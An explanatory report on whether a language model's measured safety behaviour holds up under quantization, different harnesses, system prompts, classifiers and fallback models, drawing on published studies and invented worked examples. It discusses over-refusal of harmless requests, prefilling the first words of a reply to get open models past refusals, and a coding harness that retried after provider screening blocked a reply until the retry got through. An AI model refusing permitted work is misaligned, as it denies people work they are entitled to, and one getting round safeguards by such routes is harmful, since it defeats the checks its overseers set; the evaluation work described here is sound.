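# Does a model's safety behavior survive quantization and a change of harness?

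## What a deployed model consists of, and where its refusals come from

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to continue a text. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it by sending it hundreds or thousands of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The test uses one set-up, but the people who later use the model often run another. They may use a smaller copy of the weights that stores each number with fewer bits (quantization), or put the model inside a program that gives it tools and lets it work in repeated steps (a harness). The question is whether the test result still holds in these set-ups.

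This question arises most plainly with models that run on people's own machines. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) notes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the model that the developer evaluated, and that a third party often made the copy with a single command. People tend to check that such a copy is still capable, but they take it on trust that it still refuses the same requests.

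### The parts of a configuration

A model's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves in use. Up to three parties contribute to it: the developer, who trained the weights; the host, who runs them on servers; and the deployer, who builds a product on top. One company can be all three, and someone running a model at home is both host and deployer. This section covers the parts of the configuration roughly in the order a request reaches them.

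| Part | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| External safeguards | Developer or host; the deployer may choose what happens after a block |
| Harness | Deployer, or the developer if it sells its own agent |
| System prompt | Deployer |
| Chat template | The developer writes it; the host's software applies it |
| Weights and their precision | The developer trains them; a host or third party may quantize them |
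| Sampling settings | Deployer, starting from the developer's or host's defaults |
| Serving stack | Host |

External safeguards are classifiers, filters and fallback models outside the weights. In an August 2026 post on the biology safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that look for protected biology tasks and harmful outputs. When one fires, a different model, Opus 5, answers instead. Two months earlier, the substitute was Opus 4.8, and API customers got it only if they asked for it in every request, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry did not offer the fallback on their servers, so deployers there had to build it into their own software. The same question could therefore get an answer from Opus in one product and only a refusal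 in another, even though Fable's weights were the same.

Anthropic also releases one set of weights under two names, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, the configuration for vetted customers, has looser ones. Each section of the card states which configuration the testers ran. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors.

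The harness is the prompts and software around a model that give it tools, memory and repeated steps. Many papers call it a scaffold or an agent wrapper. An "evaluation harness" is different software, which runs an agent through a benchmark's tasks. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents and found the same seven subsystems in each: the loop that alternates model calls with actions, the code that assembles prompts, the tools, the memory, the permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and the plug-ins. The agents differ widely in how much they build into each subsystem. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, gives the model one command-line tool, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex CLI has policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system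 sandbox. These controls could stop a harmful command that Mini-SWE-Agent would let through, even if the same weights produced the command in both systems.

The next component is the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, improved the model's responses. A deployer who writes a different system prompt uses the same weights without those instructions.

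The chat template is the markup that labels which text comes from the system, the user and the model. Users never see it, and small details can differ between runs. For instance, Llama's template includes a date, which Kaya had to hold constant to keep runs comparable.

The weights turn the marked-up text into a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling settings determine how the software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the one with the highest score. Otherwise the software picks at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen, and a setting called temperature controls how much more likely. Kaya used greedy decoding, with one reply per prompt in the main tests, whereas deployed models usually sample.

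All this arithmetic runs on a serving stack: the inference engine, its numerical routines (kernels), how it groups requests into batches, and the hardware. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, point out that people who compare a quantized model with its original often run the two on different engines and then attribute any difference to quantization. One library they used selected among three versions of a kernel based only on which software packages would load, and nothing reported which version had run.

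### How quantization changes the weights

Developers commonly release model weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantizing to 4 bits leaves only sixteen possible values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. For example, if four weights share a scale on which the permitted values are multiples of 0.15, the software rounds each weight to the nearest permitted multiple.

| Original weight | Nearest multiple | Weight after rounding | Error |
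|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.03 |
| −0.47 | −3 × 0.15 | −0.45 | +0.02 |
| 0.83 | 6 × 0.15 | 0.90 | +0.07 |
| −1.05 | −7 × 0.15 | −1.05 | 0.00 |

The file now needs to store only the whole numbers 1, −3, 6 and −7, which fit in 4 bits each, and the step of 0.15, which is stored once for the group. In the default 4-bit format that Kaya tested, with groups of 64 weights, this shared information brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

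A model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the products. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give −0.57 and the rounded ones give −0.45, an error of 0.12. If the third input is −1 instead, the sums are −2.23 and −2.25, an error of only −0.02, because the rounding errors nearly cancel. The effect of a fixed set of rounding errors therefore depends on the input, and so on the prompt. A real model repeats this calculation over billions of weights and many layers.

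The common formats are these:

- 8-bit formats allow 256 values per weight and roughly halve the file.
- 4-bit formats allow sixteen and cut it to somewhat more than a quarter. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats with unevenly spaced values.
- GPTQ is a method that quantizes a model layer by layer and tries to keep each layer's output close to the original.
- AWQ is a method that works out which weights matter most for typical inputs and preserves those more carefully.
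- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and comes in a ladder of levels from about 8 bits (Q8_0) downwards.

The nominal bit width is only a rough guide to the bits stored per weight. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* puts Q4_K_M, a widely used "4-bit" GGUF level, at about 4.85 bits per weight, and Kaya's Q4_K_M builds came to 5.00. For a 27-billion-weight model, Blagojevich and Sunderland list GGUF files of 54.1 gigabytes at 16 bits, 28.7 at Q8_0 and 16.6 at Q4_K_M. Quantized formats are widely used because of these savings. Kadadekar (2026) observes in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that GGUF supports much of the local use of models. People also use 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies to save memory and time.

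Unlike plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data, a sample of text that the software runs through the original model to find the rounding choices that do the least damage. Two people can apply the same method at the same bit width to the same model and get different weights because they calibrated on different text, so "the 4-bit version" of a model can refer to more than one set of weights.

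The developers of some recent models train them at low precision and release the weights in that form, so the tested weights are the same ones people download. If somebody converts the file to another format, the test does not cover the converted version.

### Refusal as learned behavior

A model's refusals come from training, not from an explicit rule in its weights. After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further so that it is likely to refuse harmful requests. This further training mostly changes the start of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama and Gemma chat models with versions that had no safety training. At each token position they measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the next token the same probabilities and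 grows as those probabilities differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Refusals typically began with "I cannot", "I apologize" or "I am unable", and even a model without safety training was likely to continue safely once its reply began with such a phrase.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) explains the concentration partly by habit: people who write example refusals put the refusal first. The training methods also penalize departures from the original model, which favors changing a few tokens and leaving the rest alone. And since a model writes each token in the light of all earlier ones, a changed opening carries the rest of the reply with it. The same dependence makes refusal fragile. Someone who can write the first words of the reply, a technique called prefilling, can often get an open model to carry on with an answer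 it would otherwise have declined. (Researchers have also linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which matters for diagnosing a changed copy.)

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, complicate this account. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each, and sampled five replies from each chain. Once they fixed the chain, the outcome varied much less, so part of the decision must be made within the chain. On prompts where different chains led to different outcomes, the opening sentence often determined the outcome in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's outputs). Given a prompt about identity theft, this model refused in all 15 runs when the chain opened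 by noting that "someone is asking me", and almost always complied when the chain opened with the model itself trying to work out how someone might do it. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

In chat models that answer directly, the words critical to refusal are the first few, but in reasoning models they may come anywhere in the chain of thought. Developers can also use training to move them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. In that model, the effect of safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

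### Why a tiny change can reverse an answer

Suppose a model receives a borderline request, and the two leading candidates for its first token are "I", which would begin "I cannot help with that", and "Sure". Their scores are 4.02 and 4.00, so greedy decoding picks "I" and the model refuses. If rounding errors from quantizing the weights lower the score of "I" by 0.03, "Sure" leads by 4.00 to 3.99, and the model continues the reply from there. If the original scores had been 7.00 and 2.00, the same error would not have changed the first token.

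Sampling reduces the effect. If these are the only two candidates and the temperature is 1, the probability of "I" is 50.5% before quantization and 49.8% after. A test with greedy decoding would show a complete reversal on this prompt, but users who sample would get nearly the same mixture of refusals and answers as before.

Quantization is only one source of such nudges. Computers round the result of every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The leading token usually stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) explains that it changes only if the disturbance exceeds the gap between the top two candidates. Even then, the new token may not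 affect the outcome, for example if "that" replaces "the".

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) puts this into a formula for reward models, which score replies to determine which of two is better. Let *m* be the original difference between the two scores and *ε* the change in that difference caused by quantization. The preference flips when *ε* moves *m* + *ε* past zero. If *ε* follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation *σ*, the chance of a flip is Φ(−*z*), where *z* = |*m*|/*σ* and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% for an exact tie, 16% at *z* = 1 and 2% at *z* = 2. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had *z* below 2.

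Blagojevich and Sunderland found much the same in a model that picks one option from a fixed list. The original model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the format. On the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident, one of the 4-bit copies changed 11 answers.

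Neither experiment measured refusals in chat, and the formula has failed in a related case. When *The Vulnerability Window* applied it to language models that judge replies in words, one 4-bit copy flipped 37.6% of its decisions against a predicted 23.6%, and many of those decisions were not close to a tie. The evidence for chat models is less direct. Kaya attributes most changed labels in an 8-bit copy to early tokens near the boundary between complying and refusing. This is plausible because the changes ran in both directions and left the overall rate about the same. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, report the same cancellation for social bias. Across 50 quantized models, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the total, and the model's uncertainty was a strong driver of the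 switches.

### Refusal, harmful compliance and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share that receive a substantively harmful answer. The two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, declines 150, answers 40 harmfully and gives useless output for the other 10. Its refusal rate is 75% and its harmful compliance rate is 20%. If a badly quantized copy turns 20 of the refusals into gibberish, the refusal rate drops to 65% and the harmful compliance rate stays at 20%. Someone who looked only at the refusal rate would mistake what is mainly a loss of coherence for a loss of safety.

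Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Wording is a common trigger. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes benign prompts that sound harmful and draw unnecessary refusals. The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the prompts used. At full precision, Qwen2.5-3B refused, fully or in part, 26.0% of the safe requests in one collection that Kaya used and 8.6% of those in another, where the safe requests imitate the style of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For Qwen3-4B the figures were 17.6% and 21.0%, so which model refuses more depends on the collection.

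A safety evaluation should measure refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on unsafe requests alone. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

Some over-refusal comes from classifiers rather than the model's weights. In a post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and that users experience this as the model refusing. Bricken and colleagues document that the API returns the same stop reason, "refusal", whether a classifier blocks a request or the model itself refuses it. A separate field can name the classifier that fired, but it is sometimes empty, so a tester who counts only stop reasons may be measuring the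 classifiers and the weights together.

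## Stating what is supposed to carry over

If a count of refusals can include a classifier's decisions as well as the model's own, a safety result could describe either the weights or the whole configuration. If it describes the weights, it should hold wherever they run. Otherwise, it holds only for that configuration. Anyone who reuses the result has to decide which interpretation they are relying on.

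### Safety as a function of weights and configuration

Let *w* stand for the weights as the developer trained them, and *c* for the rest of the configuration, including the precision at which the host stores the weights. The model's replies depend on both, so if a judge labels the replies to a fixed set of harmful prompts, the harmful compliance rate is a function *R*(*w*, *c*). A safety test measures *R*(*w*, *c*₀), where *c*₀ is the configuration the tester ran.

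The statement "the weights are safe" leaves out *c*. To make it testable, someone has to name a set of configurations *C* and a margin *δ*, and claim that

|*R*(*w*, *c*) − *R*(*w*, *c*₀)| ≤ *δ* for every *c* in *C*.

This is a claim of invariance, meaning that if the tested rate was acceptable, it stays about the same across the set. It also assumes that the prompts and the judge measure the same thing in each configuration, which needs its own check. The claim is trivially true if *C* contains only *c*₀, and almost certainly false if *C* contains every configuration that anyone could build, because that includes programs that write the first words of the reply for the model.

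A few options for each component can produce many configurations. Suppose a company plans to use three precisions, two system prompts and three harnesses, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 configurations. If the company starts from the tested one and changes one component at a time, it covers 6 and leaves 12 untested. Extending the results to those 12 assumes that the effects of the changes add up, and they may not. A quantized copy might refuse reliably under a strict system prompt and much less reliably under a bare one.

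There is still a good case for attributing safety to the weights. Training gives a model dispositions that it carries into every deployment, and where a refusal is much more likely than the alternatives, small changes elsewhere will not reverse it. The weights are also the main thing a developer hands over in an open release. The developer may include a chat template and default settings, but it cannot know what other people will build around the model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model was the same.

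However, users and attackers interact only with whole systems. In the same launch post, Anthropic reported that classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, and described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Protection against such misuse must therefore lie mostly outside the weights. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents as whole systems, and left Fable 5's fallback to another model switched on because that is what an organization would deploy.

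We can express both views in terms of *C*. When a company serves a model only from its own computers, it controls most of the components, so *C* can be small and the company can test much of it. When a developer publishes the weights, *C* includes whatever other people build with them. So the same weights could reasonably count as safe in a hosted product and unsafe as an open release.

### Four claims of different strength

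"The result still holds" can mean at least four things:

- Same labels: every test prompt gets the same label in both configurations, so churn is zero.
- Same rate: the shift is no larger than an equivalence margin that the tester declared beforehand.
- Same ranking: if model A was safer than model B in the tested configuration, it is still safer in the new one.
- No new severe failure: people who attack the new configuration, with as much effort as before, do not obtain any serious kind of harm that they could not obtain from the old one.

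In an invented example, a tester sends 200 harmful requests to models A and B and sets a margin of 3 percentage points. A red team (people hired to attack the system) also spends a fixed number of hours on model A. The tester then repeats both tests after each of four changes.

| Configuration | Harmful answers from A | Harmful answers from B | Labels changed in A | Severe failures in A under attack | Claims that fail |
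|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 20 (10%) | 26 (13%) | – | 0 | – |
| Quantized copies | 20 (10%) | 26 (13%) | 16 | 0 | Labels |
| New system prompt | 40 (20%) | 50 (25%) | 20 | 0 | Labels, rate |
| New host | 24 (12%) | 22 (11%) | 4 | 0 | Labels, ranking |
| New harness | 20 (10%) | 26 (13%) | 0 | 3 | Severe failure |

Quantization turned eight of A's refusals into harmful answers and eight of its harmful answers into refusals, so its rate of harmful answers did not change. The new system prompt doubled A's rate but raised B's by about as much, and A remained the safer model. On the new host, each model's rate shifted by only 2 points, well inside the margin, but the models had started 3 points apart and their order reversed. The new harness changed none of the answers to the 200 requests, but it gave the red team a working attack that those requests did not cover.

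If no label changes, the rate on those prompts cannot change either, and if no label changes for any model, the ranking stays the same too. No other claim in the list implies any of the rest.

Davidovich and colleagues tested two models in two harnesses and found that the models' ranking carried over but one model's success rate did not, though they measured success on coding tasks rather than safety. In OpenAI's Codex, Grok 4.5 completed 76.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9%. In xAI's Grok Build, Grok 4.5 rose to 82.0% and Luna fell to 34.5%. Someone choosing the better model would have picked Grok 4.5 in either harness, but someone using Luna's Codex rate to predict its rate in Grok Build would have overestimated it by 37 points.

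Which claim needs to carry over depends on how the result will be used. A buyer who picks a model from a public leaderboard needs the ranking to hold in their own product. A company that quotes the developer's refusal rate in its own documentation needs that rate to hold. A company that expects determined attackers needs the claim about severe failures to hold. It cannot establish this by replaying old prompts, because attackers adapt to the system they are attacking.

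The claim about labels is mainly useful for diagnosis, or for a short list of prompts that a model must always refuse. It is too strict for most deployed systems, because a system that samples its replies can produce different labels on two runs of the same configuration. External safeguards can also vary. In the coding tests, OpenAI's screening cut off some attempts at a task and let identical attempts proceed. A tester making a claim about labels should therefore compare the churn with that of a null comparison, in which nothing relevant has changed.

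### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. As with the 5.1 models, the two share one set of weights and have different levels of safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. He calls both models Mythos unless the distinction matters.

In the notation above, *w* is the same and *c* differs in one component. So which results carry over from Mythos to Fable? If no safeguard fires, the same weights answer in both, and results on such requests should carry over as long as the system prompt and the rest of the configuration match. If a safeguard does fire, the outcome depends on what it does next. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach the system and Fable's classifiers flag 300 of them. These numbers are also invented:

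| What happens to the 300 flagged requests | Harmful answers to the other 700 | Harmful answers to the 300 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model answers them, as in Mythos | 14 | 30 | 4.4% |
| The classifier blocks them | 14 | 0 | 1.4% |
| A more cautious fallback model answers them | 14 | 15 | 2.9% |
| A less cautious fallback model answers them | 14 | 45 | 5.9% |

In the last row, adding a safeguard made the measured rate worse. Something similar happened on a small scale with the previous generation. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with their safeguards on, in which one model probed the system and another scored its behavior. The audit included about 720 investigations of each configuration, and each investigation generally contained many conversations. Fable 5.1 had all the classifiers, and fell back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus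 5 for biology and AI research. Mythos 5.1 had all but the cybersecurity classifiers, and its classifiers could block a conversation but not hand it to another model.

The fallback caused minor regressions on several measures because the substitute was less aligned than the main model. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on helping with disallowed cyberattacks because it had no classifiers for them, so neither was safer on every measure. A worse score may not mean more danger. Anthropic says that a less aligned substitute is also less capable of giving serious help, and that at scores this low the audit mostly measures willingness to give slight help.

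These results qualify the inference Anthropic made in June. Its reasoning was probably sound for the average behavior of Fable 5, but partly for a reason unrelated to shared weights. Mythos 5 and the substitute, Opus 4.8, had similar levels of misaligned behavior, so swapping one for the other could hardly change the average. The inference became less accurate once the main model improved and the substitute did not.

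The difference in safeguards also affects capability and resistance to attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. If so, a red team that attacked only the main model would have missed all of them.

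The same product name can refer to different configurations. At the June launch, the version of Mythos 5 for cybersecurity partners had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while the version planned for biologists was to have only its biology safeguards lifted. In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards, so that it could measure capability, but it ran the audit with most of the model's classifiers on.

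Safeguards can also change while a model's name stays the same, so a refusal rate for "Fable 5" means little without a date. Fable 5 returned from suspension in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Some users decided that the model had become less intelligent, but paddo recounts that an outside benchmark found the weights were the same and a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also revised the system card after changing its safeguard on AI development, which now triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

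### Recording who refused

Suppose a hosted model declines 180 of 200 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 90%. According to the logs, the model itself refused 120 of them, a classifier blocked 50 before the model saw them, and a fallback model refused the other 10. A company now wants to run the same weights on its own servers without the classifier or the fallback model. If nothing else changes, the model should still refuse the 120, but nobody knows how it would respond to the other 60 because it never answered them. The new refusal rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, though without this breakdown the company would probably have assumed 90%. Only a test without the two safeguards can narrow the range.

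Davidovich and colleagues logged these routes in detail. They ran agents on 89 ordinary coding tasks, some with a security theme, under three levels of restriction. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 801 trials per model. Provider-side refusal messages appeared in 98 trials, across five of the twelve models.

| Model | Trials with a refusal message | Trials that the refusal ended |
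|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models comes partly from the harness. When OpenAI's screening cut off a reply, Codex reconnected and tried again. The retry got through in 25 of the 43 trials, and 23 of those passed. Claude Code did not retry after a refusal, so each refusal ended the trial. A tester who looked only at final outcomes would have missed more than half of the interventions on GPT-5.6 Sol.

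The seven trials for Fable 5 leave out its main safeguard, the fallback to Opus 4.8. Opus served 29.9% of the requests the agent sent to Fable. Fable alone handled 72.4% of the trials, Opus alone handled 12.9%, and the two shared the remaining 14.7%. The switch wasn't visible to the agent, so the researchers relied on the gateway's record of which model served each request. The share depends heavily on the prompts. Anthropic's launch post put fallbacks at under 5% of sessions on average, but its figure for Terminal-Bench was 20.9% of trials, and Davidovich and colleagues found at least one fallback in 27.6% of their trials.

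One task, on protein design, combined two routes. The classifiers sent every request to Opus 4.8, and then Opus 4.8 refused as well. That refusal came back as an ordinary completed reply, so the routing software had nothing to retry. A table of results would show this as a refusal by Fable 5, although Fable 5 had answered none of the requests.

The same issue affects public comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. The launch article separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. The distinction matters because the firm tested proprietary models through their developers' servers, with whatever safeguards these apply, but ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup is a sensible simulation of what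 a motivated attacker would face. But a proprietary model might rank above an open one because of its classifiers, and a company that puts its own filter in front of the open model could find the order reversed.

For each response, a tester should save the name of the model that served it, the stop reason, the full text of any refusal message, the name of any classifier that fired, and the number of retries. If a provider does not reveal some of this, the tester should label the source of the refusal as unknown rather than attribute the refusal to the weights.

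### The record to write before testing

Before running anything, the tester should write down every component of both configurations, with versions. The records that Davidovich and colleagues published are a good example. They list the exact identifier of each model, the version of each harness, and a digest (a fingerprint of the file's contents) for the benchmark. Opus 5, which came out after the other runs had finished, did not work with the frozen version of Claude Code, 2.1.206, so the researchers ran it on 2.1.220 and recorded the exception. Its requests under the old version had failed before the agent received any usable reply, and the researchers excluded those failures as incompatibilities. Without the version numbers, a reader might have mistaken those failures for the model's behavior.

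Customers cannot see a version number for some components, such as the routing service in those tests and, often, hosted classifiers. The tester can record the date for these components and run the two configurations during the same period, so that an unannounced change affects both. The customer's account can also matter. OpenAI gives organizations in its Trusted Access for Cyber program a more permissive service, and the researchers were not enrolled. Optional modes also belong in the record, such as Fable 5.2's fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times faster.

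Here is a record for a simple case, which is also invented. A company wants to run an open model on laptops, but the developer tested the model on a server.

| Component | Tested configuration | New configuration | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Release 1.0, with checksum | Release 1.0 | No |
| Precision | 16-bit | One Q4_K_M file, with checksum and the version of the software that made it | Yes |
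| Chat template | File supplied with the release | Copy stored in the GGUF file | It should not; compare the text |
| System prompt | None | None | No |
| Sampling settings | Greedy, one reply, 512-token limit | The same | No |
| Harness | None | None | No |
| Serving stack | Server engine and version, GPU model | llama.cpp build number, laptop model | Yes |
| External safeguards | None | None | No |
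| Prompts and judge | 200 prompts, judge version 2 | The same | No |

The company's quantization test also changes the serving stack. The company can make its claim about the two changes together, which is all it needs to approve this product. To measure the effect of quantization alone, it would have to add a third configuration that runs the 16-bit weights in llama.cpp.

The last line of the record is the claim, for example, "On these 200 prompts, the harmful compliance rates of the two configurations differ by no more than 3 points." The company should write this before it sees any results. In the first invented table, at least two of the four claims still held after each of the four changes, so a tester who chose the claim after seeing the results could have reported success every time.

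## Checking that the test measures the same thing in both configurations

A limit of 3 points on the difference between two rates is meaningful only if the test measures the same thing in both configurations. Suppose a new harness makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and the judge checks only the first sentence for a refusal. The measured refusal rate would fall sharply even if the model declined the same requests as before.

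### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have this problem when they give one questionnaire to different groups. If nurses score higher than teachers on a stress questionnaire, they may be under more stress, or they may understand one of the questions differently. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined the property that rules out the second explanation. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the definition as

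*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *X* is the score, *ξ* the underlying trait, *g* the group and *F* the probability distribution of scores. The "groups" can also be the same people at different times, as Wu, Li and Zumbo note, or people who fill in the same questionnaire on the web and on paper, as in *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats on the Assessment*. The web-and-paper case is the closest parallel to a change of configuration.

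For a safety test, let *θ* be the model's underlying safety and *c* the configuration. The requirement becomes

*P*(*X* | *θ*, *c*) = *P*(*X* | *θ*).

Measurement invariance requires the score to be the same in both configurations whenever the model's underlying safety, *θ*, is the same. The configuration may still change *θ*. If a harness makes a model more willing to help with crimes, *θ* falls and the score should fall with it. The test fails the requirement when the score changes but *θ* does not. Measurement invariance is therefore a property of the test, unlike the invariance in the previous section, which concerns the system's rate.

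Psychologists often use a simple linear model, in which the score on item *i* is *X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ. Here *α* is a baseline, *λ* is how strongly the item responds to the trait, and *ε* is noise. Suppose two models have underlying safety of 90 and 70, and ignore the noise:

| Configuration | *α* | *λ* | Score of model A (90) | Score of model B (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 10 | 0.8 | 82 | 66 |
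| Baseline drops | 4 | 0.8 | 76 | 60 |
| Response weakens | 10 | 0.4 | 46 | 38 |

When the baseline drops, both models lose 6 points without becoming any less safe, so a claim about their ranking would still be correct even though a claim about the rate would not. When the response weakens, the gap between the models also halves, so ordinary noise could more easily reverse their order.

Psychologists estimate *α* and *λ* from many people's answers. A tester comparing two configurations of one model has only one respondent and cannot observe *θ*, so they have to look for specific ways the test might have changed. Invariance isn't guaranteed just because every respondent is a language model. Sühr and colleagues argue that it is doubtful even between models, because developers fine-tune them on different data.

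Using a single *θ* also assumes that safety is one quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and used the 134 models with complete labels to estimate how many traits lie behind the scores. One trait explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Three traits explained 77%: refusal strictness, truthfulness and what the paper calls contextual harm. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are also the only two scored by simple text matching, so part of what they have in common may be the scoring method. A tester should therefore check invariance for each benchmark separately, not for a combined safety score.

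### Six models in three harnesses

The largest test of this problem for harnesses comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The study covers six models in their February 2026 versions: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered the same questions in four configurations:

- Direct call: one prompt and one reply.
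- Tool-using loop (ReAct): the model could reason, use a calculator, a scratchpad or a text search of the prompt, and continue for up to five rounds.
- Added critic: a second instance of the model reviewed the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first could then revise it once.
- Splitting (map-reduce): the model broke the task into sub-questions, separate workers answered them, and a final call combined their answers.

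The four benchmarks had 2,617 items, which produced 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of these and analyzed the remaining 60,112. Of the excluded responses, 2,000 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro. Before collecting data, he registered a margin of ±2 points for treating a harness as equivalent to a direct call.

The models responded safely to 75.9% of the items in direct calls. The table shows how many points each harness added or took away. The rows for single benchmarks use only items scored in both configurations.

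| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Tool-using loop | Added critic | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | The right answer to a question designed to reveal social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | An answer that does not just echo the user's opinion | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | The true answer, not a popular misconception | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
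| All four pooled | | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The pooled shifts for the loop and the critic were statistically detectable but fell within the equivalence margin. The shift for splitting was far outside it, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.1 to −6.4. But equivalence in the pooled results is weak evidence of equivalence on any one benchmark. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark were equivalent individually, and the critic's small average shift combines a large loss on BBQ with a gain on TruthfulQA.

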